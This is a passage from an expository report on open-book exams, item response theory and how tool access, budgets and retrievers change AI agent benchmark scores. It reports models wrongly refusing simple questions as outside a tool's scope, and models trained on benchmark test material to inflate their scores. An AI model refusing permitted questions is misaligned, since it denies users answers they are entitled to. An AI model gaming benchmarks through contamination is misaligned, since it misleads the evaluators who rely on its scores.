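The difficulties in these last two studies are not percentages of correct answers. They come from the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, which places candidates and questions on one scale:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

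The table applies the formula to two invented questions and a candidate of ability 0.

| | Difficulty, closed-book | Chance of success | Difficulty, open-web | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with searchable keywords | 1 | 27% | −0.5 | 62% |
| Complicated patient | 0.5 | 38% | 1 | 27% |

Web access reverses the two questions' order of difficulty. It also raises the candidate's expected score from 0.65 to 0.89 out of 2. If the examiner keeps using the closed-book difficulties, a score of 0.89 corresponds to an ability of about 0.5, so the examiner would wrongly conclude that the candidate had improved.

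It is odd that a question should become harder when candidates have more time and resources, since they can ignore both. A misleading web page could lead candidates to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Another possible cause is the Rasch scale, which measures a question's difficulty relative to that of the other questions.

Suppose every question in an exam has difficulty 0 and every candidate has ability 0, so candidates get 50% right. With web access, they get 73% right on the half of the questions they can look up, and still 50% on the rest. If the examiner keeps the average difficulty at 0, the model estimates the candidates' ability at 0.5, the difficulty of the searchable questions at −0.5 and the difficulty of the others at 0.5. These estimates reproduce both percentages, but the unsearchable questions now appear half a unit harder even though candidates did just as well on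 them as before.

The family medicine board ties its scale to earlier difficulties rather than to an average of 0, but the same distortion arises if some of the questions that anchor the scale have become easier. Some of the 60 "harder" questions may therefore have become harder only relative to the rest. Comparing the percentages of correct answers for physicians of similar ability would show how many.

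### Recalibration and equating

To keep scores comparable, the board recalibrates questions, which means estimating their difficulty again from answers that candidates gave under the new conditions. This is part of equating, the process of putting scores from different versions of an exam on a common scale. It usually works like this:

1. The examiner chooses anchor questions, whose difficulties are known from an earlier exam.
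2. The examiner holds those difficulties fixed while estimating the candidates' abilities and the difficulties of the other questions.
3. For each anchor, the examiner calculates the displacement, which is the difference between its fixed difficulty and the difficulty that the new answers imply.
4. If an anchor has moved too far, the examiner treats it as a new question and estimates its difficulty afresh.
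5. The examiner then applies the same pass mark to both versions.

In the two-question example, recalibration would change one question's difficulty from 1 to −0.5 and the other's from 0.5 to 1, and the candidate's estimated ability would return to 0.

The method depends on finding anchors whose difficulty has not changed. If web access made every question easier by the same amount, the examiner would see no displacement and would conclude that the candidates were more able. O'Neill and colleagues recommend anchors with many earlier responses, which makes the old difficulty estimates precise but does not guarantee that they are still correct.

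Recalibration does not establish which construct the scores measure, because two physicians with the same adjusted score may have relied on memory and searching to different degrees.

### Why both studies can be right

Both medical studies measured difficulty, but the rise that ABIM found was in discrimination. The Rasch model assumes that all questions discriminate equally, so the family medicine study could not have confirmed or contradicted ABIM's result on discrimination. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each question its own discrimination:

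P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A resource can raise the average discrimination while making some questions easier and others harder. The questions can also still share a single strong dimension after their difficulties change, because the same ability can still govern success on all of them. ABIM said that the open-book format would probably have little effect on its pass rate, but a pass rate can stay the same when question difficulties change, because it depends on total scores, and gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

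The conditions also differed. ABIM's physicians had one medical reference and about two minutes per question, while the family medicine physicians had the whole internet and five minutes, which gave them far more opportunity to search by keyword.

### Item response theory for AI models

Researchers now fit the same models to AI systems, treating each system as a candidate and each benchmark task as a question. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 11 agents that attempted 250 software security tasks four times each. The agents fell into three tiers, and the predicted chance of success on a task of median difficulty was 77% for the top tier, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lowest. On 66 of the tasks, the strongest agent's predicted chance of success was below 50%.

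The top and bottom tiers are about 1.5 units apart on the Rasch scale, which equals the shift in the invented keyword question above. If a tool made one task that much easier, it would help as much on that task as replacing a bottom-tier agent with a top-tier one.

An agent's estimated ability describes its tools as well as its model. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that the ability figure may absorb the effects of the scaffold and tools, while a task's difficulty figure may reflect how familiar the task is, how strict its grading is and whether it is feasible at all. In Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, the researchers separate some of these influences by writing an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part:

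P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)))

They can use this formula to predict how a model will perform in a scaffold it has not been tested in, provided they have data on each separately. Their predictions on four coding benchmarks were significantly better than simple baselines. But the formula assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount on every task, so it could not account for a new search tool that helped with some tasks and hindered others, as web access apparently did for the family physicians.

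Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found that the scaffold made little difference to agents' success on scientific tasks. They used item response theory to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning from separate diagnostic questions, then tried to predict its success as an agent. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. The study tested only three models and two scaffolds. Both scaffolds gave the agents tools, so the study does not show how agents perform without them.

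Discrimination is harder to estimate for AI models than for students because there are fewer models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items across eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold among items within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on all eight.

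Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how stable the estimates were by repeatedly splitting the models into two halves. They used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items and the other half to re-estimate their discrimination. The items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. When the group of models is small, an item can separate them perfectly by chance and receive an enormous discrimination estimate. When the researchers added prior assumptions that pull extreme values back, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

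### The same questions with and without tools

Several research teams have given AI models the same questions with and without tools, and found gains and losses that don't show in the total score. In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 11,572 questions about images. Its accuracy rose only from 57.8% without tools to 60.1% when it could search the web, open pages and run code. It answered 9.7% of all the questions correctly without tools but incorrectly with them, so tools must have corrected its answers to roughly another 12%.

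*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for two smaller agents that write code to crop images or do calculations. Its figures below cover only the questions where the agent used a tool.

| System | Wrong without tools, right with them | Right without tools, wrong with them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Pan and colleagues) | about 12% | 9.7% |
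| DeepEyesV2 (Guo and colleagues) | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Thyme (Guo and colleagues) | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Some of these changes are probably run-to-run variation, which an evaluator could measure by running the model twice without tools and counting the answers that change. Differences between whole groups of questions are more reliable, since chance variation largely averages out. With tools, Qwen3.5 gained 10 points on VisualSimpleQA but almost nothing on WorldVQA, though both are sets of factual questions about pictures. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that search helped with questions about the economy and sport but was often neutral or harmful for questions about politics and science.

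Searching can make a question harder for an AI model in at least two ways. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where the model remembered the right value but a search returned a wrong one, which the system then used in its calculation. In other cases, the search found nothing useful, and the model gave no answer to a question it might have answered from memory.

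Access to a tool can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't use it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, and paired each with a related tool that could not answer it. Six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5% with one available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. For example, it could name the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but when it had a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information.

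The size of the fall depended on the subject. With the tool available, the median model correctly answered 91% of questions about measurement but only 37% of those about indefinite integration, where the tool calculated definite integrals. None of the six models tested is a current leading model, and adding one sentence to the instructions raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, so these losses may not occur with newer models or better instructions.

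### Difficulty and discrimination in agent evaluations

The uneven change in difficulty should also occur with agents, because its cause in people probably lies in the questions and the web rather than in the candidate. Web pages state the answers to some questions, while other questions require the candidate to combine facts or exercise judgement.

The questions that change with access to resources will often be different for agents than for physicians. An agent may already know a fact that a physician has to look up, in which case search cannot make the question much easier. It can also read many pages in five minutes, so the complicated cases that hurried physicians got wrong need not become harder for it. And an agent may lose marks on an easy question because it misunderstands what its tools are for. Evaluators therefore cannot use research on physicians to identify the affected questions,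 or reuse difficulties estimated without tools. They have to recalibrate the questions with agents that have the tools.

There is less reason to expect the rise in discrimination among AI models. It probably occurred at ABIM because the more knowledgeable physicians made better use of UpToDate, but a more knowledgeable AI model may not be better at searching. In a small experiment on estimating statistics, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) gave four models access to web search. GPT-5.2, the weakest of them without search, was the only one that improved. Its median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but the change was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro became significantly worse. If weaker models usually gain and stronger ones lose, search will lower discrimination.

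Even an increase in discrimination may be unwelcome. In the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, the six models scored between 94.8% and 99.8% without the tool, so the questions hardly separated them. With the tool, the scores ranged from 23.4% to 100%, but the questions now separated the models by their tendency to refuse questions outside a tool's scope. For an evaluator who wanted to measure knowledge of geography or chemistry, these differences would be construct-irrelevant variance.

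Discrimination is also hard to estimate with few test takers. Suppose an item's correlation with the rest of the test is 0.35. With 400 physicians, about as many as in each half of the ABIM trial, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.43. With 11 agents, it runs from about −0.32 to 0.79, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the item discriminates well or not at all. Adding items does not solve this, because the same 11 agents answer all of them.

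Three of the six models that Paturi and colleagues tested belong to the Gemini 2.5 family and could share the same weakness, which makes the effective number of models even smaller. Differential item functioning, a method from item response theory, can check for such group effects. It compares groups of equal estimated ability and looks for items on which one group still does better. When *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied it to a safety benchmark, only OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11, had enough for a stable comparison. Overall ability also does not fully predict which items an individual model gets right, so *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model with a term for how well each language model suits each item.

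The best available evidence on how changing test conditions affects item statistics comes from translation. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 language models the same 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages. They then measured how closely the rankings of the questions matched across languages, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With the two-parameter item response model, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Estimates from separate halves of the models within a single language agreed strongly, so small samples are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Adding a search engine is a different change from translating a question, but evaluators should not assume that it will affect discrimination any less.

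Evaluators can test whether tool access changes how well items discriminate between agents by running every agent on the same items with and without tools, several times each, and estimating discrimination separately for the two conditions. Repeating the analysis with one model family left out at a time would show whether the result depends on any one family.

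## Time limits and permitted materials as test conditions

Physicians in the ABIM trial spent 39% longer on each question when they could use UpToDate, and *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education* cites increases of 10% to 60% from earlier research. If an examiner allows references but adds too little time, candidates can look up answers to only some of the questions, and their scores depend partly on which ones they choose.

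### Rationing lookups

Suppose Ana and Ben have two hours for 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each question takes 80 seconds to read and answer, which leaves 40 minutes for references. A lookup takes two minutes and always gives the right answer, so each can make 20. Both know the answers to 30 questions and can only guess at the others. Ana looks up 20 questions that she can't answer. Ben looks up the first 20 on the test, half of which he already knew.

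| Expected score out of 60 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No references | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| References, two hours | 52.5 | 45 |
| References, time to look up everything | 60 | 60 |

Ana and Ben know the same amount and search equally well, so the gap of 7.5 marks comes only from how they rationed their lookups. Rationing well means judging which answers are doubtful and how long each would take to find. A doctor between appointments does the same, so some examiners will want to measure this skill. For an examiner who wants to measure only medical knowledge, the skill adds construct-irrelevant variance. Candidates can also practise it. In *Online Open-Book ABEM Exams*, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) advises them to plan a strategy beforehand because they may not have time to look up every question.

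In a Dutch study by Dijksterhuis, Jozwiak and colleagues (2013), *An exploratory study into the effect of time-restricted internet access*, 153 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 150 questions without the internet, handed in their answers, and then had only 30 minutes online to change them. In a questionnaire afterwards, 95% of respondents said they had not had enough time online. On average, trainees changed 8.4 answers, 6.7 to a correct answer and 1.7 to an incorrect one. They most often changed their answers to questions about facts and percentages, or to questions on which they had at first declined to choose. Scores rose for trainees in every year of training, but no comparison group had the extra half hour without the internet, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the questions.

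*Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* (2018) used results from 546 physicians who took a real recertification exam in a medical subspecialty between 2013 and 2016, some with references and some without. After adjustment for initial certification exam scores, physicians averaged 534 points with references and 473 without. Those with references were also 13.47 times more likely to finish a section with less than a minute left. This ratio does not show how common the problem was, because a rise from 1% to 13% would produce about the same ratio as a rise from 5% to 67%.

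The researchers did not assign physicians to the two groups at random. Their adjustment could not account for differences that arose after initial certification, such as how much each physician had prepared. If many physicians with references ran out of time, the gap of about 60 points may understate how much references would help under a longer limit.

### How much candidates consult their materials

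*Crib Sheets and Exam Performance in a Data Structures Course*, by Hamouda and Shaffer, reviews a study by Boniface (1985) and later research. In Boniface's study, 30 psychology students took a three-hour open-book exam while observers noted every five minutes whether each was consulting a book, consulting notes, writing or doing something else. Students who spent more time consulting their materials scored lower, and those with better marks on two earlier closed-book exams consulted them less. Burns (2014) found the same pattern with crib sheets, which are short notes that students prepare and bring to the exam. The correlation does not prove that consulting materials lowers marks, because weaker students have more to look up.

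*Open-book tests* (Westerkamp, Heijne-Penninga and colleagues, 2013) found no significant correlation between consulting references and scores among 816 Dutch medical students. Second-year students consulted references on 87% of the questions and third-years on 73%. The study counted the questions on which students consulted references, not the time they spent doing so, so checking one figure counted the same as reading three pages.

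The time limit may also explain the result. In *Directing students to profound open-book test preparation* (2010), apparently a study of the same students, they had three hours for 30 open-book questions, or six minutes each, compared with less than two minutes for a closed-book question. With so much time, poorly prepared students could compensate by looking more things up. Second-years who had prepared more deeply tended to finish slightly sooner (a correlation of −0.14), but the researchers found no such relationship among third-years. Marjolein Heijne-Penninga, who worked on this research, concluded in the University of Groningen's *The future lies in open book tests* (2010) that the tests lasted too long.

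No time limit is neutral, then. A short one rewards good rationing, while a long one lets candidates replace preparation with lookups.

### Crib sheets, textbooks and unequal materials

Gharib and colleagues (2012) compared crib sheets with full textbooks. In three sections of an introductory psychology course, they rotated closed-book, crib-sheet and open-book formats across three exams, so that each exam appeared in every format. Students scored highest with the book, lower with a crib sheet and lowest with no materials. In a statistics course, crib-sheet and open-book scores did not differ significantly. Students who did well in one format also tended to do well in the others. When Gharib first allowed books, he expected everyone to get an A, but he told NPR that scores were "not that much higher" (WWNO, 2012).

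Other studies found even smaller effects. Hamouda and Shaffer list six studies on whether crib sheets raise scores. Four found no improvement, and one found improvement on only one of six exams. In one of the four, Hindman (1980) had 52 students prepare crib sheets and then drew lots before each test to decide whether the class could use them. Scores with and without the sheets did not differ significantly, although a study this small could miss a modest effect.

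In their own data structures course, Hamouda and Shaffer examined what students had written on their note sheets. Students whose notes covered a topic well scored higher on comprehension questions, but not on questions that required more advanced thinking.

Differences in materials can add construct-irrelevant variance. Some candidates may have annotated editions, which Walland mentions, or a second screen, which ACEP recommends for an online exam. Students' own notes are harder to classify, because choosing what to include takes some understanding of the subject. Examiners can reduce these differences by giving everyone the same reference, as ABIM did, or by specifying the permitted book and inspecting it. Under the University of Auckland's *Book designations for examinations*, examiners must check restricted materials during the reading period, and in the strictest category candidates may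 not mark the text.

### Budgets for agents

Evaluators can limit an agent's time, tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), turns, tool calls or spending. These limits are not interchangeable. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests judgements about scientific ideas, reports that raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 often more than doubled its token use. One reason is that a model normally rereads the earlier transcript at each step. If every step adds one unit of text, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 units over 15 steps and 465 over 30.

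An agent can also exceed a limit if the software doesn't check it continuously. In *GateTruth* (2026), an evaluation of hardware design, the software checks an agent's tokens, time and tool calls only between steps, so a single long step can go over the limit.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a larger token budget raises the scores of six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks. The table gives the average gain from the usual budget to the extended one. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

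| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

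The usual budget was adequate for some benchmarks and much too small for others. A low budget can also understate progress between model generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones did, though this result rests on only 12 problems.

Part of the gain came from retries, which would also raise a student's exam score. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. In half the runs, the agent was also told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

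The amount of its budget that an agent uses does not show how capable it is. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that agents solved more of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as their budgets grew. But on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek agents used. The heaviest users were not the strongest, as was also true of Boniface's students. Low use can also mean that an agent gave up. On one part of *GateTruth*, Llama 4 Maverick used almost none of its budget and met none of the eight objectives.

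### Search engines and scaffolds

For a search agent, the closest equivalent of a better textbook is a better search engine. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which let them change the model and the retriever (the program that finds documents matching a query) independently.

To build the collection, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions with its answer and had it find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking whether the documents were sufficient, and 830 questions remained. Chen and colleagues then searched for fragments of each question to collect distractors, which are plausible but unhelpful pages. Each question has on average about six supporting documents and 76 distractors.

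They compared several retrievers, including BM25, an older method that matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings. For two models, they also skipped the search and supplied all the supporting documents.

| Model | BM25 | Neural retriever | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | – |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | – |
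| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

These models are no longer current, but the comparison still shows how much a score can depend on the retriever. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Opus 4 with BM25 and lost to it with the neural retriever. An evaluator who tested o3 with the neural retriever and GPT-5 with BM25 would rank them in the wrong order. The last column suggests that GPT-4.1 failed mainly because it did not find the documents. The model was partly responsible for that, since it wrote the queries and decided when to stop searching.

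The scaffold also affected scores. Each search returned five results, and the agent saw only the first 512 tokens of each. When Chen and colleagues let agents open whole documents, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, but Qwen3-32B's rose only from 10.4% to 11.7%. Qwen3-32B opened a document about once every four questions, another case of the fingertip effect.

A model's settings can matter as much as its tools. With the neural retriever, the smaller of two gpt-oss models scored 13.4% on its low reasoning setting, with about 2 searches per question, and 34.6% on its high setting, with about 24.

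*HybridResearcher* (2026) compares three scaffolds while keeping the model, databases and retrieval system the same. Its own scaffold did best with all three models tested, but the advantage was largest for Qwen3.5-397B and smaller for GLM-5.2, so an evaluator cannot correct for the scaffold by subtracting the same amount from every model's score. Agents given the same documents may also search them in different ways. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), some agents search the BrowseComp-Plus documents through an index, while others search the files with ordinary terminal commands.

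### Frozen collections and the live web

According to *CAFE* (2026), live search reflects realistic browsing, but its results change, which makes experiments hard to control and repeat. In the live-web test in *HybridResearcher*, the agent queries one commercial search service first and reads pages through another company's service only if the evaluator has an access key. Two teams running the same software could therefore give their agents different versions of a page.

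With a frozen collection, later teams can give new models exactly the same documents. Evaluators can also keep out pages that leak the answers, and because they know which documents support each answer, they can check whether an agent found them. But the collection ages, so it cannot test whether an agent finds recent facts, as *LiveBrowseComp* does. It may also favour some agents. For example, Chen and colleagues dropped 124 questions for which o3 produced no usable evidence, which could help models that search like o3.

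Chen and colleagues tested whether a small collection makes searching too easy by adding web pages until it held 9.8 million documents. They call this a tenfold increase, but their counts imply almost a hundredfold. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller collection is sufficient for comparing systems. The test is weak support for comparing strong agents, because it covered only two models, both of which scored about 10% or less.

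Researchers have since built much larger frozen collections. *CORE* (2026) uses the original BrowseComp-Plus documents, 6.1 million Wikipedia pages, and ClimbMix, a web collection of 553 million documents. *CMASS* (2026) adapts questions from four earlier benchmarks to ClimbMix. The ClimbMix search index takes up 559 gigabytes, which is small enough for academic researchers to run themselves. Developers can also train a model on ClimbMix, then compare its answers from memory with its answers from searching the same documents.

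A frozen collection is better for finding out whether a new model or retriever caused an improvement. Testing on the live web gives better evidence of how a finished product will perform for its users, provided the evaluator records the search service and the test dates.

### One limit or a curve

The rule that examiners should standardize conditions or report them applies directly to agents because it does not depend on human psychology. If two test takers had different time limits or materials, ability is only one possible explanation for the difference between their scores. For agents, the conditions include the budget and its unit, the tools, the scaffold, the search engine or document collection, and the number of attempts. The finding about rationing also applies, with changes. An agent limited to 20 tool calls faces the same choice as Ana and Ben, but it can plan for the limit only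 if it has access to that number.

Examiners have to choose one time limit, because a student cannot take the same exam afresh with one, two and three hours. Evaluators can give an agent a large budget, record how many tokens it had used when it first reached the right answer, and calculate its score at every smaller budget:

score at budget *t* = runs that succeeded within *t* tokens / all runs

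The resulting curve can show differences that a single limit would miss. In *OfficeTown* (2026), one version of an agent finished with a higher score than another on GDPval, a test of professional work, but needed more turns to reach a score of 50. Which version is better depends on how many turns the user will pay for. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. Scores at the high end are evidence of what well-funded users could achieve, while scores at the low end are evidence of what people with fewer resources could achieve.

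An agent may stop long before it has used a large budget, so *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) resumes the same session until it reaches 100 million tokens. To study smaller budgets, *OfficeTown* and *Beyond Success Rate* apply lower limits to runs that had already finished. But an agent that expected a large budget may have spent its early steps exploring, and might have answered sooner if it had known it had less. To measure how well an agent rations its lookups, evaluators need to run it again and tell it the smaller limit at the start.

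## Effects on studying, learning and anxiety

Much of the research on open-book exams concerns effects other than scores. An exam can change how students prepare, how they feel while taking it and what they remember afterwards. Of the 37 studies that Durning and colleagues reviewed, 20 dealt with preparation and 14 with anxiety.

### Preparation

The results on preparation were inconsistent, but when preparation differed, students usually studied more for the closed-book exam. Their study methods did not seem to differ. Most comparisons of performance found either no significant difference or higher scores on the closed-book exam, particularly when students had prepared more for it.

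A book is unlikely to lower scores by itself. One likely explanation is that open-book exams tend to have different questions, with more application and less recall, as Sherbino notes in *If access to Google is universal, should exams be open-“book”?*, a podcast summary of the review. Students' inexperience with open-book exams may also matter, since Durning and colleagues found only one study of performance whose students had taken them before. However, *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* reports higher scores on an open-book medical school exam, even on questions that tested understanding or application.

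Durning and colleagues judged the quality of the studies adequate for their purpose, while Sherbino called it poor to moderate. Thirty-four of the 37 studies were each done at a single institution, and few allowed internet use, so they are weak evidence about open-web exams.

An experiment gives better evidence that expecting an open book reduces studying. Agarwal and Roediger (2011), in *Expectancy of an open-book test decreases performance on a delayed closed-book test*, told participants which kind of test to expect. Those who expected an open book spent less time studying and did worse on a later closed-book test of comprehension and transfer (applying what they had learned to new questions). But these participants had prepared for an open-book test and were given a closed-book one, and studying less may be sensible for someone who expects to have the book. The lost learning matters if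 they will later need the knowledge without a book. Walland notes that teachers can arguably reduce the problem by having students practise under open-book conditions.

### Retrieval practice

The format may also affect learning during the test. People who take a test on something they have studied often remember it better later than people who study it again. Psychologists call this the testing effect. A common explanation is that recalling information, known as retrieval practice, strengthens the memory and creates more ways to reach it.

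Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read prose passages and then either recall them or reread them. The students took a final test five minutes, two days or a week later. In such experiments, students who reread typically remember as much as those who practiced recall, or more, after five minutes, but clearly less after a week.

The effect also occurs in schools. Carpenter, Pashler and Cepeda (2009), in *Using Tests to Enhance 8th Grade Students’ Retention of U.S. History Facts*, had 62 pupils review some facts by answering questions and checking the answers, and others by rereading them. Nine months later, the pupils had forgotten most of the material but did best on the facts they had been quizzed on, earning an average of 3.1 of 30 points, compared with 2.2 on those they had reread and 1.6 on those they had not reviewed.

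In *Examining the Testing Effect with Open- and Closed-Book Tests*, Agarwal, Karpicke and colleagues (2008) found little difference between the two formats in how much students later remembered. Their 36 students each read several passages of about 1,000 words, each under a different condition, and took a closed-book test on all of them a week later. If the benefit of testing comes from the effort of recall, an open-book test should teach less, because students can copy the answer. *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention* (2014), a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies), provides some support for that premise, because it found larger benefits from tests that require recall than from tests that require only recognition.

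| What students did with the passage | Score on first test | Score a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Read it once | – | 46% |
| Read it, then took a closed-book test | 72% | 59% |
| Read it, took a closed-book test, then checked their answers | 69% | 68% |
| Read it, then took an open-book test | 81% | 65% |

Students later remembered about as much after the open-book test as after the closed-book test with feedback, perhaps because an open book gives feedback too. A student who misremembers a fact can correct it at once by checking the book.

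### Do closed-book tests teach more?

Permzadian and Cho (2025), in *Does Test Format Affect Learning?*, combined 44 effects from studies with 3,499 participants. They estimated the overall difference in averages between open-book and closed-book exams at −0.22 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), with a 95% interval from −0.75 to 0.32. The negative sign probably favours open-book exams, because the researchers treat a positive change as a benefit for closed-book ones.

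The interval is too wide to support their conclusion that the formats are comparably effective. It is compatible with a large advantage for one format or a modest one for the other. A single experiment with 3,499 people in two equal groups would give an interval about 0.13 wide, and this one is 1.07 wide, so the results must differ greatly from study to study. One source of variation was the delay before the later test, as closed-book exams compared better when the delay was longer (slope 0.02). The type of question may be another. In a laboratory study by Roelle and Berthold, closed-book practice was better when students summarised a text, and open-book practice was better when they drew inferences from it.

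A companion review, *Does the Format of an Assessment (Closed Book or Open Book) Affect Learning?* (Permzadian and Cho, 2025), also found mixed effects on learning, but concluded that students consistently forgot less after closed-book tests. It measured forgetting as the percentage change in score between a first test and a final one. This measure favours closed-book tests, because a book raises the first score without necessarily adding anything to memory. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, scores fell by 20% after the open-book test and by only 1% after the closed-book test with feedback, yet students ended up remembering nearly the same amount in both conditions.

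The clearest result in favour of closed-book practice comes from a German university. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2019), in *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes*, suspected that a week was too short for a difference to appear. They randomly divided 59 first-year psychology students between two parallel seminars. Both groups answered the same two or three short questions in the last ten minutes of seven lessons, but only one group could consult notes and handouts.

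| Later test | Closed-book practice | Open-book practice |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise quiz on the practice questions, a week after the last lesson | 45% | 37% |
| Course exam, nine new questions on the same topics | 61% | 48% |
| Course exam, 21 questions on other topics | 63% | 58% |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant, but the third was not. The 13-point gap on the exam equals a little over one question out of nine, and its 95% interval is roughly 4 to 22 points.

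Each condition had only one seminar, so any other difference between the seminars could have contributed to the results. One of the researchers taught both and expected the closed-book group to do better. Only 19 of 29 closed-book students attended the surprise quiz, compared with 27 of 30 open-book students, so the less motivated closed-book students may have stayed away. This is less of a concern for the exam, which everyone had to take.

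Even if the practice format caused the gap, retrieval may not fully explain it. Students who answer without notes find out what they don't know, and may then ask more questions in class or study more at home. Rummer and colleagues didn't record questions in class or study at home. The small difference on other topics makes a general increase in studying less likely, but the closed-book students could still have studied the practised topics harder.

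### Anxiety

Examiners often adopt open-book exams partly to reduce stress, and many students think they do. In *Assessing Medical Student Perceptions of Open-Book Exams for Self-Directed Learning*, 77 of 129 students strongly agreed that open-book exams cause less stress. *The relationship between academic assessment and psychological distress among medical students* reports that over 80% of participants interviewed straight after an open-book test said they felt less stressed.

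The evidence that open-book exams reduce anxiety is weaker when researchers measure anxiety in both formats. Hong, Go and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a blended design of closed-book and open-book examinations*, gave 89 dental students a 20-item questionnaire with statements such as "I have difficulty breathing while taking a test". On a scale from 1 to 4, anxiety averaged 2.11 for the closed-book exam and 2.13 for the open-book exam. But the closed-book exam was a midterm in a classroom, and the open-book exam was a final that students took online with their cameras on. The stress of a final exam could have hidden a calming effect of the book.

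Durning and colleagues concluded that students may overestimate how much an open book reduces their anxiety. They also pointed out that anxiety can motivate students to study, so reducing it would not necessarily raise scores. This weakens one of Permzadian and Cho's reasons for using more open-book exams, that such exams relieve test anxiety.

These effects on students have no established counterpart in agents. The anxiety questionnaires cover worry, trembling and a dry mouth, and an agent's statement that it is nervous does not show that it has a state like a student's. If stressful wording in the instructions changes an agent's score, evaluators can measure that change without assuming that anxiety caused it.

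### Fixed models, memory and training

The findings on learning do not carry over to a model with fixed parameters. Retrieval practice works because recalling something changes a person's memory, but closed-book tests do not change the model's parameters, however many it takes. The prospect of having a search engine does not reduce how much it studies, either.

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can learn from a test, but unlike a student, it does so by storing text. A correct answer copied from a web page is as useful in its notes as one it remembered. Open-web tasks might teach the agent more than closed-book ones, because without a source it could save a wrong guess and reuse it. This is conjecture, though students who get no correction can also retain their mistakes. An evaluator who wants independent results should clear the notes between tasks.

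Training does change the parameters, and training on test-like material can raise scores sharply. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023), researchers trained small models on the practice questions that accompany benchmarks. One model with 1.3 billion parameters raised its score on a Chinese test from 24.2 to 48.6, though it had seen very little Chinese. When the researchers also included the test prompts, another model of that size beat one with 65 billion parameters on a reading test. These gains are more like those a student makes by working through past papers with the answer key. They are not evidence of retrieval practice, because training supplies the correct answers and adjusts the model towards them.

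### Washback

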